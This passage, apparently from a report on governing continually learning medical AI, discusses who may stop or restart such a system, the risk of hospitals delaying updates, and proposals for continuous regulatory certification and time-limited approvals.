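More people are allowed to stop the system than to restart it, because a needless pause in learning usually does less harm than a dangerous update. This reasoning applies less well to delaying an update, because if many hospitals keep old versions, the manufacturer has more systems to monitor and a repair may reach some patients weeks late.

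The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes continuous certification, in which regulators can see a system's behaviour in real time. A regulator could then act before complaints built up, but it would need enough staff to interpret the data, and safeguards for the patients whose data it saw. A less demanding measure follows from the Initiative's suggestion that evaluations should include a validity period. An approval could lapse after 30 days or 144 updates, whichever came first, so someone would have to re-examine the assistant even if no alarm had gone off.
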